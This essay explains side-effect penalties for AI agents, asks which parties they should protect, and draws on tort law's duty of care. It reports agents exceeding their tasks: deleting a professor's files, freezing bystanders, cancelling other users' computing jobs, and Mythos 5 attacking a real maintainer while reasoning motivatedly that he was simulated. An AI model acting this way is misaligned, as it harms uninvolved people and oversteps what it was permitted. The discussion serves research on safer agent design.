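# Deciding which agents a considerate AI's side-effect penalties should protect

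## How a side-effect penalty takes other agents into account

A side-effect penalty is a term that lowers an artificial agent's reward when the agent's actions damage something outside its task. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Designers use such penalties because they cannot list in advance everything an agent should leave alone. The best-known penalties measure damage by what the agent itself can no longer do afterwards. Others measure it by the effect on other parties' welfare or options, so their designers must also decide which parties count. The *acting agent* is the AI agent whose reward contains the penalty, and a *protected party* is anyone whose losses the penalty counts.

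### Damage the task does not mention

An agent that maximises reward for one thing is indifferent to everything else. Suppose it is rewarded only for carrying a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The agent earns the same reward whether or not it breaks the vase, so it takes whichever path is shorter, and may break the vase without intending to or even noticing.

Something similar happens with the language-model agents that now operate computers on written instructions, although no explicit reward steers them from step to step. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 (*Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*) that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had Anthropic's Claude renumber some pages, and it deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus. Baude later recovered the files from Dropbox.

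Two benchmarks from the same autumn indicate how often agents cause this kind of damage while completing a task. In one task from *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the user wants a script that adds the contents of a second file to a first and can run several times without adding them twice. The agent meets this requirement by emptying the second file, which nobody asked it to change. Across 150 such tasks, frontier agents completed 95% on average, but only 37% without causing the harm being tested. Chen and colleagues had searched for small rewordings that led other agents to cause damage, so the 37% describes hard cases rather than ordinary use.

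*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks that are closer to routine office work. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made a change the user had not authorised, such as commenting on a linked internal ticket when answering a customer's email. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the share was 12.8%, falling to 4.1% when ambiguous requests were excluded.

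*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines reports of file damage, 42% of which involve harm outside the project the agent was working on. A penalty can reduce this kind of harm too. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein penalised language-model agents for harm to an absent team. Harmful favours between the agents fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, partly because the agents helped one another less.

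### State, reward and value

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the agent stands, whether the fridge door is open, and who holds the key. A *reward* is the number an agent receives after each action, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state. An agent's *value function*, V, gives the total reward it can expect from a given state onward if it follows its policy.

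Suppose a student loses one point per step and needs eight steps to cook in a clean kitchen. The value of the clean kitchen to that student is −8. If somebody has left a mess that takes two steps to clear, the value drops to −10, so the mess leaves the student 2 points worse off. Many formulas include a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the worked examples below, γ is 1.

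### Penalties on the agent's own abilities

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, apply this kind of measure to the acting agent itself. *Attainable utility* is how well a party could achieve a given goal from the present state. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals next to its real task. For each action a in state s, it compares how well the agent could pursue every auxiliary goal after taking the action with how well it could do so after doing nothing (∅):

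penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Qᵢ is the attainable utility for goal i. The agent receives its task reward minus a multiple of this penalty, rescaled to make the units comparable. The auxiliary goals can be random. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals tends to stay able to pursue the goal the designer should have written down. In small simulated grid worlds, five random goals were enough. The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues want this because an agent that escapes being switched off becomes more able to pursue its goals, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that gain.

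The penalty measures losses against a *baseline*, which here is what would happen if the agent did nothing. If the baseline were the starting state, the agent would be penalised even for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If it were the world in which the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then throw the vase away, because the vase would have been lost without the agent. Turner and colleagues therefore make a new comparison between acting and not acting at each step, which they call the stepwise inaction baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps that baseline but penalises only decreases.

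*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) treats side effects as important because someone may later want the agent to do other things in the same place. It proposes rewarding the agent for its ability to complete possible future tasks, such as putting flowers in a vase, which it can't do if it has broken the vase. On its own, this reward gives the agent a reason to interfere with people. If a human eats a meal, every later task involving the food becomes impossible, so the agent does better by taking the food away. Krakovna and colleagues address this by running a default policy, such as doing nothing, alongside the agent and ignoring future tasks that would have become impossible under the default.

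They run the default from the beginning of the episode rather than step by step, and justify this with an example. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and a draught will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. The stepwise comparison penalises the agent for opening the door, which the task requires. Once the door is open, however, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the comparison gives the agent no further reason to close the door. This example favours running the default from the beginning of the episode, whereas the earlier example of the vase on the conveyor belt favours the stepwise baseline.

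Whatever the baseline, both methods protect other people only to the extent that they need what the agent needs. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues describe a robot that finishes its job but keeps the household's only screwdriver. The robot is at least as capable as before, but anyone else who needs a screwdriver is worse off. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues make the related complaint that work on side effects has typically looked at passive things, such as broken or unreachable objects, and not at another agent who is trying to act.

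### Putting other parties into the reward

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, write the value functions of other parties directly into the acting agent's reward. While the task is running, the agent receives its own reward r₁, multiplied by a coefficient α₁. On the step that ends the task, in the final state s′, it receives

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · F(s′)

where F(s′) expresses how good the final state is for the others. The numbers α₁ and α₂ are *caring coefficients*. A caring coefficient is the number that multiplies one party's welfare in the acting agent's reward. With α₂ = 0 the agent is oblivious to everyone else, and with α₁ = 0 it ignores whatever reward its own actions bring in.

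The acting agent will rarely know exactly what others want. F therefore works with a set of possible value functions, each with a probability P(V). One V may stand for one person, or for one guess about what a single person is after. Alamdari and colleagues consider three forms of F:

- **Expected value:** Σ P(V) · V(s′), the average value of the final state over all the possibilities.
- **Worst case:** the smallest V(s′) among all value functions with a probability above zero.
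- **Decreases only:** Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the initial state and serves as the baseline.

Only the last of these is strictly a penalty for side effects, because the other two also reward the agent for making people better off than they were before it acted. The three forms can lead the agent to act quite differently, as an invented example shows. Two parties, A and B, are equally likely to use a room next. At the start, the room is worth 10 to A and 4 to B, and the agent can leave it in one of three conditions.

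| Condition of the room | Value to A | Value to B | Expected value | Worst case | Decreases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 | 4 | 7 | 4 | **7** |
| Rearranged for A | 18 | 2 | **10** | 2 | 6 |
| Rearranged for B | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | **6** | 5.5 |

Averaging favours A, whose large gain outweighs B's loss. The worst-case form favours B, who has least, and accepts a loss to A. The decreases-only form leaves the room unchanged. Alamdari and colleagues found that the three forms also differ in a grid world where six agents want to play with one doll. The optimal policy under the expected value leaves the doll near the majority, while the worst-case policy minimises the distance to the agent furthest away. Under the decreases-only form, the doll stays where it is because moving it would make one of the six worse off.

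*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, points out that the decreases-only form still allows an agent to harm someone and then do just enough good to make up for it. Since min(V(s′), V(s₀)) depends only on a party's total, washing someone's floor can cancel out breaking their cup.

### The kitchen and the peanuts

The main evidence that considering other agents' value functions helps comes from a simulated kitchen in which every action loses the agent one point. Alamdari and colleagues compared three acting agents: one with no penalty, one that considered future tasks as if it would perform them itself, following Krakovna and colleagues, and one that considered the next user's actual value function.

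In the peanut scenario, preparing food contaminates the kitchen. Before cooking, the next user must spend one step cleaning it, or two steps disinfecting it if they have an allergy. The agent with no penalty leaves the mess. The agent that imagines itself as the next cook spends one step cleaning because it has no allergy, so the allergic next user still cannot cook. Only the agent with a model of the next user's allergy spends two steps disinfecting, and the next user then loses nothing.

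In a second scenario, a tall agent that plans for its own return may put the salt shaker on the top shelf, so a shorter successor has to take an extra step. When the two users have the same abilities, as in a scenario about closing the fridge, the two penalties produce identical behaviour. In another scenario, the acting agent spends one step turning on an oven it did not use, which saves the next person two steps of preheating. The agent is helping here rather than just avoiding harm, because the penalty uses the expected-value form.

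The experiment is modest because the acting agent knew the next user's value function for certain. It shows what an agent can do once it knows about an allergy, but not how it would find out. Alamdari and colleagues warn that an agent with a mistaken distribution over value functions could fail to accommodate others or even harm them.

### Separate weights: the garden

So far the others have shared a single coefficient. A more general version gives each party i its own coefficient αᵢ and its own expected value Vᵢ, so that the final step brings

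α₁ · r₁ + γ · Σᵢ αᵢ · Vᵢ(s′)

In the standard illustration, the acting agent and two others want to get from one corner of a grid to the exit, and each loses one point per step. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), which restates the 2022 formulas, calls the other two Alice and Bob. Alice has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points if someone walks through it. The acting agent can go through the garden, go around it, or build a fence, which takes 50 points from its score and also keeps Bob out. The agent gives itself and Bob a coefficient of 1, and only Alice's coefficient varies.

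Suppose that the way around is four steps longer and that Bob, who comes later, takes the shortest path open to him, which upsets Alice if it leads through the flowers. The figures here exclude Alice's own walk and the steps that everyone has to take anyway. If the agent goes through the garden, Alice loses 40 points in all, because Bob upsets her a second time. If the agent goes around, it loses 4 points and Alice loses 20 because of Bob. With the fence, the agent loses 54 points, Bob loses 4, and Alice loses none. The totals, weighted by the coefficients, are as follows.

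| Alice's coefficient | Through the garden | Around it | Fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | −4 | −58 |
| 1 | −40 | **−24** | −58 |
| 10 | −400 | −204 | **−58** |

The choices in bold match the behaviour that Alamdari and colleagues report. With a coefficient of 0 the agent tramples the flowers, at 1 it walks around them, and at 10 it builds the fence. With these numbers, the agent starts to walk around once the coefficient exceeds 0.2 and to build once it exceeds 2.7. Alice and her flowers are the same in every row, but in the last row Bob walks four extra steps so that her garden survives. Those steps are small compared with her multiplied loss.

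Too large a coefficient can make the agents worse off overall. In another grid world, where agents need a single key to enter a factory, a small positive coefficient is enough to make the first agent put the key back. This greatly benefits the second agent, with little or no loss to the first. With a much larger coefficient, the first agent hauls materials to the factory for the second, and their average reward falls.

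### Welfare and options

A value function measures how well a party will do under the policy it follows, with reward standing in for welfare. A side-effect penalty can instead protect a party's *options*, the courses of action open to it, whether or not it is likely to take them. Klassen and colleagues do this by counting the goals that other agents could have reached before the acting agent's plan but can no longer reach afterwards. Each goal can be weighted by how likely someone is to pursue it, or by how important it is that they remain free to. Klassen and colleagues also count a stricter kind of loss, where a goal is still within reach but another agent's particular plan for reaching it no longer works.

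Alamdari and colleagues have a version of their reward based on other agents' options. In reinforcement learning, an "option" is a ready-made routine with a set of states from which it can start. When the task ends in state s′, the acting agent receives a reward based on the probability that the next agent's option can start from s′. In their example, five agents may each need a key to collect a parcel, but they can't all enter the same rooms. When the coefficient on this reward is 1, the acting agent drops the key in the nearest room, which two of the five can enter. At 5 it walks to a room open to four of them, and at 25 to the common area, which is open to all.

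The two measures can give different results. If a robot takes away someone's kitchen and delivers better meals than they used to cook, a penalty on lost welfare may be zero, while a penalty on lost options will not be. Options are also easier to protect than welfare when one knows little about what people want. But an options penalty protects bad options along with good ones unless someone weights them differently. Alamdari and colleagues mention such weighting for a deer whose option is to eat the vegetable garden.

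### Others who do not respond

All these results rest on the simplifying assumption that the other agents follow fixed policies and act only after the acting agent has finished. They do not bargain, retaliate or learn that a considerate agent will make way for them. The 2021 version sketches a reward for agents who act at the same time, giving the acting agent a share of the others' estimated rewards at every step, but it also keeps the others' policies fixed. Alamdari and colleagues defend the assumption on the practical ground that a designer often cannot make the people around an agent cooperate. The assumption is reasonable for a shared student kitchen but less so for a dispute, where people adapt to what the other side does.

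If the agent is rewarded for others' welfare only at the end of the task, and their prospects are negative, it can avoid the negative reward by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with the expected-value form when there is no discounting, every step gives the agent a negative reward, and it is possible to finish. The incentive may remain outside those conditions. Adding up different people's rewards also raises the old philosophical problem of comparing one person's gains with another's. Alice's 20 points and Bob's 4 are on a common scale only because the example puts them there, and a party whose rewards are expressed in large numbers will dominate the sum.

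### The missing list

Without discounting, and in its simplest form with no baseline, the future-tasks method is a special case of the considerate reward in which the sum includes only the acting agent's own value functions. In the peanut scenario, the two methods differ in whose value functions they include.

The candidates for protection differ in their relation to the agent. Its *principal* is the person or organisation whose instructions it acts on, and the principal's wishes normally enter through r₁, the reward for the task. A *bystander* is someone affected by the agent who is neither its principal nor attacking anyone, as Alice is when the agent is running an errand for somebody else. An *attacker*, or adversary, is someone wrongfully harming or threatening another. Other AI systems and animals may also be present, and the 2021 version even mentions climate and waterways as things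 an agent should consider.

The formula accepts any of these at any weight, but it does not determine which parties to include or how to weight them. A coefficient of zero removes a party from consideration, and a negative one, as Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge, rewards the agent for making that party worse off. In their 2024 restatement, they suggest giving larger coefficients to whoever is worse off, but that rule applies only to parties already in the sum. If Bob were on his way to burn down Alice's house, a coefficient of 1 would still penalize the agent for every step that the fence added to his walk.

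## Bystanders: people the agent affects but does not serve

An agent's principal has some protection even without a side-effect penalty, because the principal writes the instructions and can correct the agent or stop using it. Bystanders can do none of this. Alice never agreed to have an agent walk past her garden, and she cannot tell it to go around. If the reward leaves out her losses, her flowers are safe only if the principal happens to care about them.

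Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms and popular times for a manager. The manager's calendar improves, but everyone else finds it harder to organise their work. This can happen without the assistant intending it or even knowing about it, and a manager who sees only a better calendar has little reason to complain.

If the assistant counts the colleagues' losses, the manager will sometimes get a worse room. People who use an assistant may reasonably expect it to compete a little on their behalf, and one that always gave way would be of little use to them. So although bystanders' lack of consent is a good reason to give them a caring coefficient above zero, it does not show that the coefficient should be as high as the principal's.

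### Measuring a bystander's loss of influence

Because an assistant may not know what bystanders want, Yang and colleagues measure a bystander's losses by *empowerment*, which is how much a party's actions influence what happens next. They define it as the mutual information between the party's next H actions and the state H steps later:

E(s) = I(next H actions ; state after H steps | current state s)

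Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Suppose a bystander chooses at random among four moves. If each move leads to a different square, the bystander's empowerment over one step is 2 bits. If boxes block two of the moves, so that the bystander stays put after either one, empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If someone holds the bystander still, all four moves have the same result and empowerment is zero.

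Yang and colleagues add up this quantity over an episode, with later steps counting for less, and call the total J. The *bystander disempowerment* caused by an assistant with policy π is

D = J(reference policy) − J(π)

where both terms refer to the bystander's empowerment. The reference policy belongs to another assistant in the same surroundings, and the user and the bystander follow the same rules of behaviour in both cases. If D is positive, the assistant has disempowered the bystander.

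Empowerment differs from a count of the places a bystander can still reach. If an assistant carried someone from room to room, that person could still end up in every room, but their own actions would no longer determine which. Their empowerment would fall even though the number of reachable places stayed the same. Like an options penalty, however, empowerment also counts influence that the bystander has no use for.

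Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about when helping a user disempowers a bystander. It concerns actions that, compared with the reference assistant, increase the user's expected empowerment and reduce the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be how much more often the assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant would, and let ε be the most the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. If η · δ is greater than ε, the bystander is disempowered.

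For example, suppose the assistant takes 20 more of these actions and the bystander loses at least 0.1 bits each time, for a total of at least 2 bits. If everything else gains the bystander at most 1.5 bits, the net loss is at least 0.5 bits. The proof is little more than this subtraction, and ε is hard to know in advance, but the theorem is still useful because it emphasizes what the assistant repeatedly chooses to do. A corridor that an assistant could block is harmless as long as the assistant has no reason to block it.

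### Four hundred small grids

Yang and colleagues tested this on 400 randomly generated 5×5 grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk to a goal, score a point and receive a new goal elsewhere. The assistant learns either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither objective includes the bystander. The grids fall into four groups of 100, which differ in what the assistant can do. The reference assistant acts at random. The table gives the share of grids in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

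| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximization | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistant hindered the bystander in several ways. In one grid, an assistant that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, an assistant that could move any box left the bystander shut in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there. A penalty with inaction as its baseline would not count this second case, but the case counts here because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box.

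More ability sometimes reduced the harm to the bystander. Under empowerment maximization, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that such an assistant has more ways to help the user, so it is less likely to obstruct the bystander by accident.

The difference between the two objectives was largest when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Under goal inference, the assistant froze the bystander whenever it tried to move while the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that the assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal, and that freezing removes the noise. Under empowerment maximization, the assistant calculates the user's empowerment by simulating futures in which the bystander moves at random. This calculation already accounts for the bystander's movements, so the assistant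 gains little by stopping them.

If this is right, the 27% reflects the assistant having less reason to freeze anyone, not greater concern for the bystander. Simulating other people differently might have given it a reason to freeze someone.

These percentages don't estimate how often real assistants disempower people. The program that generates the grids places the user where boxes can trap it, and a random assistant is an odd baseline. When it can freeze people, it presumably does so sometimes, which lowers the standard in the last row. Yang and colleagues also estimate empowerment only three steps ahead and assume that everyone moves at random, so their estimate captures a corridor the assistant has already blocked but not one it is about to block.

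### What protection costs the user

The obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the objective. Yang and colleagues tried this with a joint objective:

J(user) + λ · J(bystander)

Here λ is the bystander's caring coefficient, set to 1. The experiment used a separate set of 110 grids in which a walker has to pick up a key before entering the goal. In 106 of them, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander. Switching to the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 grids and made no significant difference to it in the rest. Across all 106, the user's reward fell significantly and the bystander's rose.

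Yang and colleagues comment that there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize". No measurement taken in a grid could show that 1 is the right value for λ. An invented example shows how much depends on it. Suppose that leaving a corridor open gives the user 4 bits of empowerment and the bystander 5, while blocking it gives the user 6 and the bystander 1. The assistant blocks the corridor if

6 + λ > 4 + 5λ

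which means whenever λ is below 0.5. If two bystanders are in the same position, the threshold drops to 0.25, and with ten it is 0.05. Equal weights therefore have very different effects in a private flat and in a railway station. In a crowd, an assistant that counts everyone equally will hardly serve its own user at all. It would also need to know which actions are open to each bystander, which Yang and colleagues consider potentially unrealistic.

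Even without a ground truth, some weights are more reasonable than others. A weight of zero is hard to defend, since everyone who uses an assistant is also a bystander to other people's assistants. Someone who did not know whether they would be the user or the bystander would probably accept a small loss as a user to avoid a large one as a bystander. That favours a modest positive weight, like the small coefficient that was enough to make the agent return the key in the factory example.

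A designer could also drop λ and let the assistant do its best for the user as long as no bystander falls below a baseline. This avoids the railway station problem, where many small losses add up to outweigh the user's interests. But someone still has to choose the baseline and decide how much loss to tolerate, and in a busy place, almost everything the assistant could do may leave somebody slightly worse off.

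### Absent teams and other people's agents

Language-model agents also harm people who are not there to object. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, two agents work on separate tasks in a shared code repository. One agent needs a change to a file the other owns. It is supposed to ask a reviewer, but the reviewer is unavailable, so the file's owner often makes the change as a favour. On some tasks, the obvious change breaks a service belonging to an absent team, although a harmless alternative exists. By default, neither agent knows about this damage or loses any reward for it.

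Across four models, 43.7% of the favours on these tasks harmed the absent team. The share was at most 1.4% with Claude Sonnet 5.5 but reached 75.2% in one condition with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Choudhury and colleagues tested remedies on one model, GPT-6 Luna. Besides the penalty, they tried feedback that traced each failed test to the edit that caused it. The third column below is the number of favours multiplied by the share that did harm.

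| Condition | Favours per 100 tasks | Harmful favours per 100 tasks | Tasks completed by the agent asking for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 77.5 | 34 | 77.5% |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5 | 17 | 70.5% |
| Feedback on what broke | 87 | 18 | 83.5% |

With the penalty, the agents that needed help completed 7 percentage points fewer of their tasks. The feedback protected the absent team almost as well, and the agents that needed help completed more tasks than before. Much of the harm therefore seems to have come from ignorance rather than a conflict of interest. But the feedback arrives only after something has broken, so the absent team is harmed before the agent can learn to avoid it.

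Under a stricter rule, agents were to edit only what their own task required. This eliminated favours, but the agents that needed help could not complete their tasks.

When everyone has their own agent, each user is a bystander to all the other agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single agent serving everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings where people share something scarce, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. The separate agents produced worse results for the group in all four settings.

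With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the single agent achieved 64%. In group food orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

Some agents also took resources from bystanders. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher overall than runs of the same scenario without it, possibly because the agents were clearing away less valuable work. If so, a considerate reward that adds up everyone's expected welfare could favour the interference, while one that counts only losses in welfare would penalise it.

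Disregard for others explains only part of the teams' poor results. In large teams many agents never did anything, and in the group orders agents often placed the order before reading the others' messages. The ordering agent honoured the special request in 19–36% of runs when the request had not yet reached it, and in 56–68% when it had. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a check that prevented agents from ordering until they had read their messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns honoured the request, compared with 46% of reruns without the check. Having the information clearly helps, but even agents that had received the request often failed to honour it.

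### Knowing that someone is a bystander

An incident in July 2026 let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test whether a model treats people differently once it has evidence that they are bystanders. AISI had been testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempted attack on a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) found that it caused no real-world harm.

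During the attack, the model described its targets as part of the simulation. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the situation without internet access and adding up to 16 pieces of information to the summary the model was working from. Each piece indicated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test or that the internet was real.

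As expected, after about four additions the model usually answered, when asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it was left to carry on with its task, the additions did not change the attack rate. Even with all 16, it continued in every run. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they answered that this would harm real people.

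The terms of the considerate reward help to separate two possible explanations. Suppose an action gains the agent g, and would cost the other person L if that person is a bystander, which the agent believes with probability p. An agent with caring coefficient α goes ahead if

g > α · p · L

If α is zero, evidence about p makes no difference. Language models contain no such coefficient, but a model that gave bystanders no weight while working on a task would behave the same way. Alternatively, a model might give them weight but estimate a low p whenever a high one would interfere with the task.

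Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of both explanations. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs with an attack included explicit reasoning about harm, so many attacks went ahead without any mention of the people affected, which fits the first explanation. The arguments that the models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real support the second. Mythos 5, for instance, took a file meant for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. It produced more invalid arguments than any other model tested. All the invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning".

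The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the agent gives bystanders too little weight, training needs to increase it. If the agent misjudges who is a bystander because the truth would be inconvenient, a larger weight may only increase the temptation to misjudge. In that case, it would be better to have a separate system with no stake in the task decide who is a bystander.

In another test with 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did, but that is not good evidence that either model was concerned for bystanders. The newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, which may explain their restraint. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for not going through with an attack. All these results come from exercises where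 the task is to attack something, and models may treat bystanders better in ordinary work.

### Written rules

Developers also put in writing whom their models should serve. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) introduces the document Anthropic uses in training to shape Claude's values and behaviour. It lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. The maintainer in the AISI incident did not belong to any of these groups.

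Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the constitution. One way this could happen, Järviniemi and colleagues suggest, is that training may influence a model's answers to direct questions more reliably than its conduct during long, difficult tasks. A developer therefore has to test a rule about bystanders by watching what the model does when the rule gets in the way of finishing a task.

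Such a rule also needs a limit, because almost anything an agent does online affects somebody it doesn't know about. Negligence law has the same problem with human conduct, and one of its limits is whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the harm.

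## Duty of care: how tort law decides who is protected

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation, and negligence is the tort of causing harm by carelessness. A person suing for negligence must show four things: the defendant owed them a *duty of care*, which is a legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure certain others; the defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would; the breach caused them harm; and the harm is of a kind that courts compensate. Judges use the duty requirement to decide who can claim at all.

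Much of the modern law on duty of care goes back to *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932). May Donoghue fell ill after drinking most of a bottle of ginger beer and then finding the remains of a snail in it. A friend had bought the bottle, so Donoghue had no contract with the shop or the manufacturer. The House of Lords held that, if her story was true, the manufacturer owed her a duty of care anyway.

Lord Atkin, one of the judges, remarked that earlier courts had sorted duties into an elaborate set of categories, such as those owed to landlords, customers, tenants and strangers. A claimant could be sure of being owed a duty only if the case fit one of them. Atkin looked for what the categories had in common and proposed that people must take reasonable care not to injure their neighbours. He defined a neighbour as anyone "so closely and directly affected by my act" that I ought to have them in mind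 when I decide what to do. Donoghue qualified as a neighbour because a manufacturer who seals a bottle knows that somebody will drink from it and that nobody can inspect the contents first.

The designer of a side-effect penalty is in much the same position as the courts before Atkin, because a list of protected parties written in advance will leave somebody out. Under Atkin's principle, the action determines who is on the list.

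### The woman at the other end of the platform

The most famous dispute about how far this class extends is *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad Co.*, which the New York Court of Appeals decided in 1928. Two railway guards dislodged a man's package while helping him onto a moving train. The package was small and wrapped in newspaper, but it contained fireworks, which exploded on the rails. The shock knocked over scales many feet away, and they injured Helen Palsgraf, who was waiting for a different train. The trial court awarded her $6,000, but the Court of Appeals reversed the award by four votes to three.

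Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the guards had done her no wrong. They may have been careless with the man's package, but nothing about it suggested a danger to someone standing so far away, and she could not base her claim on a wrong to him. Cardozo wrote that "risk imports relation", meaning that a duty exists only towards people whom a reasonable person would recognise as being at risk.

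William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes "the world at large" a duty not to threaten the safety of others unreasonably. Once someone breaks that duty, anyone actually injured may claim, up to a limit called proximate cause. He imagined a chauffeur who carelessly hits a car full of dynamite. The explosion kills a pedestrian nearby, cuts an office worker a block away, and startles a nursemaid ten blocks away, who drops a baby. The pedestrian's family can recover and the baby cannot, but Andrews admitted that logic does not determine where to draw the line between them. Judges draw it based on convenience, public policy and a rough sense of justice.

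The disagreement between Cardozo and Andrews matters less for an agent that has yet to act than it did for Palsgraf. Andrews's method starts from the catastrophe and looks back at its causes, which an agent cannot do in advance, and a harm it could not have foreseen cannot influence its choice. The two views can still differ over small risks to many people. Suppose an action gives each of a million strangers a one-in-a-million chance of injury. Each stranger may be too remote to have a claim on Cardozo's view, but the action may well be careless on Andrews's, since the chance that at least one of them gets hurt is about 63%. A penalty that adds up expected losses matches Andrews's view in this case.

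In the UK Supreme Court's *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), the injured woman was much closer to the incident than Palsgraf, but the police had not noticed her. Two officers tried to arrest a suspected drug dealer in a shopping street in Huddersfield. He struggled and backed into Elizabeth Robinson, aged 76, and all three men fell on top of her. The trial judge found the officers negligent but believed the police were immune from such claims. The Court of Appeal held that they owed her no duty.

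The Supreme Court found in her favour. The officers had foreseen that the suspect would try to escape, and in a busy street he might well knock somebody over, so they owed a duty to pedestrians close by. His decision to resist did not excuse the police, because it was what they had to guard against. One officer accepted that he would not have attempted the arrest if he had known that someone was in danger.

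His ignorance was no defence, because the test is what a reasonable officer would have foreseen and noticed. An objective test like this is useful for AI agents that convince themselves there are no bystanders. Mythos 5, for example, often argued that the maintainer it was attacking was simulated. A bad argument like that would remove the agent's duty if the duty depended on the agent's own beliefs, but not under an objective test.

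Atkin's principle has not fully replaced the old classification. Lord Reed, who gave the lead judgment in *Robinson*, explained that courts normally apply established principles and consider whether a duty would be "fair, just and reasonable" only when a case is new. A case in which an AI agent caused the injury might well be new, and foreseeability alone would then not decide whether a duty exists.

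### Burglars keep some protection

None of these claimants had done anything wrong. Courts have also had to decide what people owe to someone who is breaking in.

Intruders had been entering Bertha Briney's empty Iowa farmhouse for ten years. In June 1967, she and her husband Edward tied a shotgun to a bed and wired the trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, and Bertha suggested the legs instead. A month later, Marvin Katko broke in to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door and lost part of his shinbone. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld a jury's award of $20,000 in compensation and let stand another $10,000 in punitive damages, which the Brineys had not challenged in time.

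*Katko* is about excessive force rather than carelessness. An owner may use reasonable force to protect property, but not force likely to kill or seriously injure, and may not use a mechanical device to do what would be unlawful in person. Meyerowitz (2019), in *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, connects the case with machines that guard property. Like a spring gun, an agent with standing orders to repel intruders is something its owner sets up beforehand and leaves. The Iowa judges cited earlier cases in which spring guns had killed a policeman who opened an unlocked shop door and a boy at a chili stand. Presumably the owners had not meant to stop either of them.

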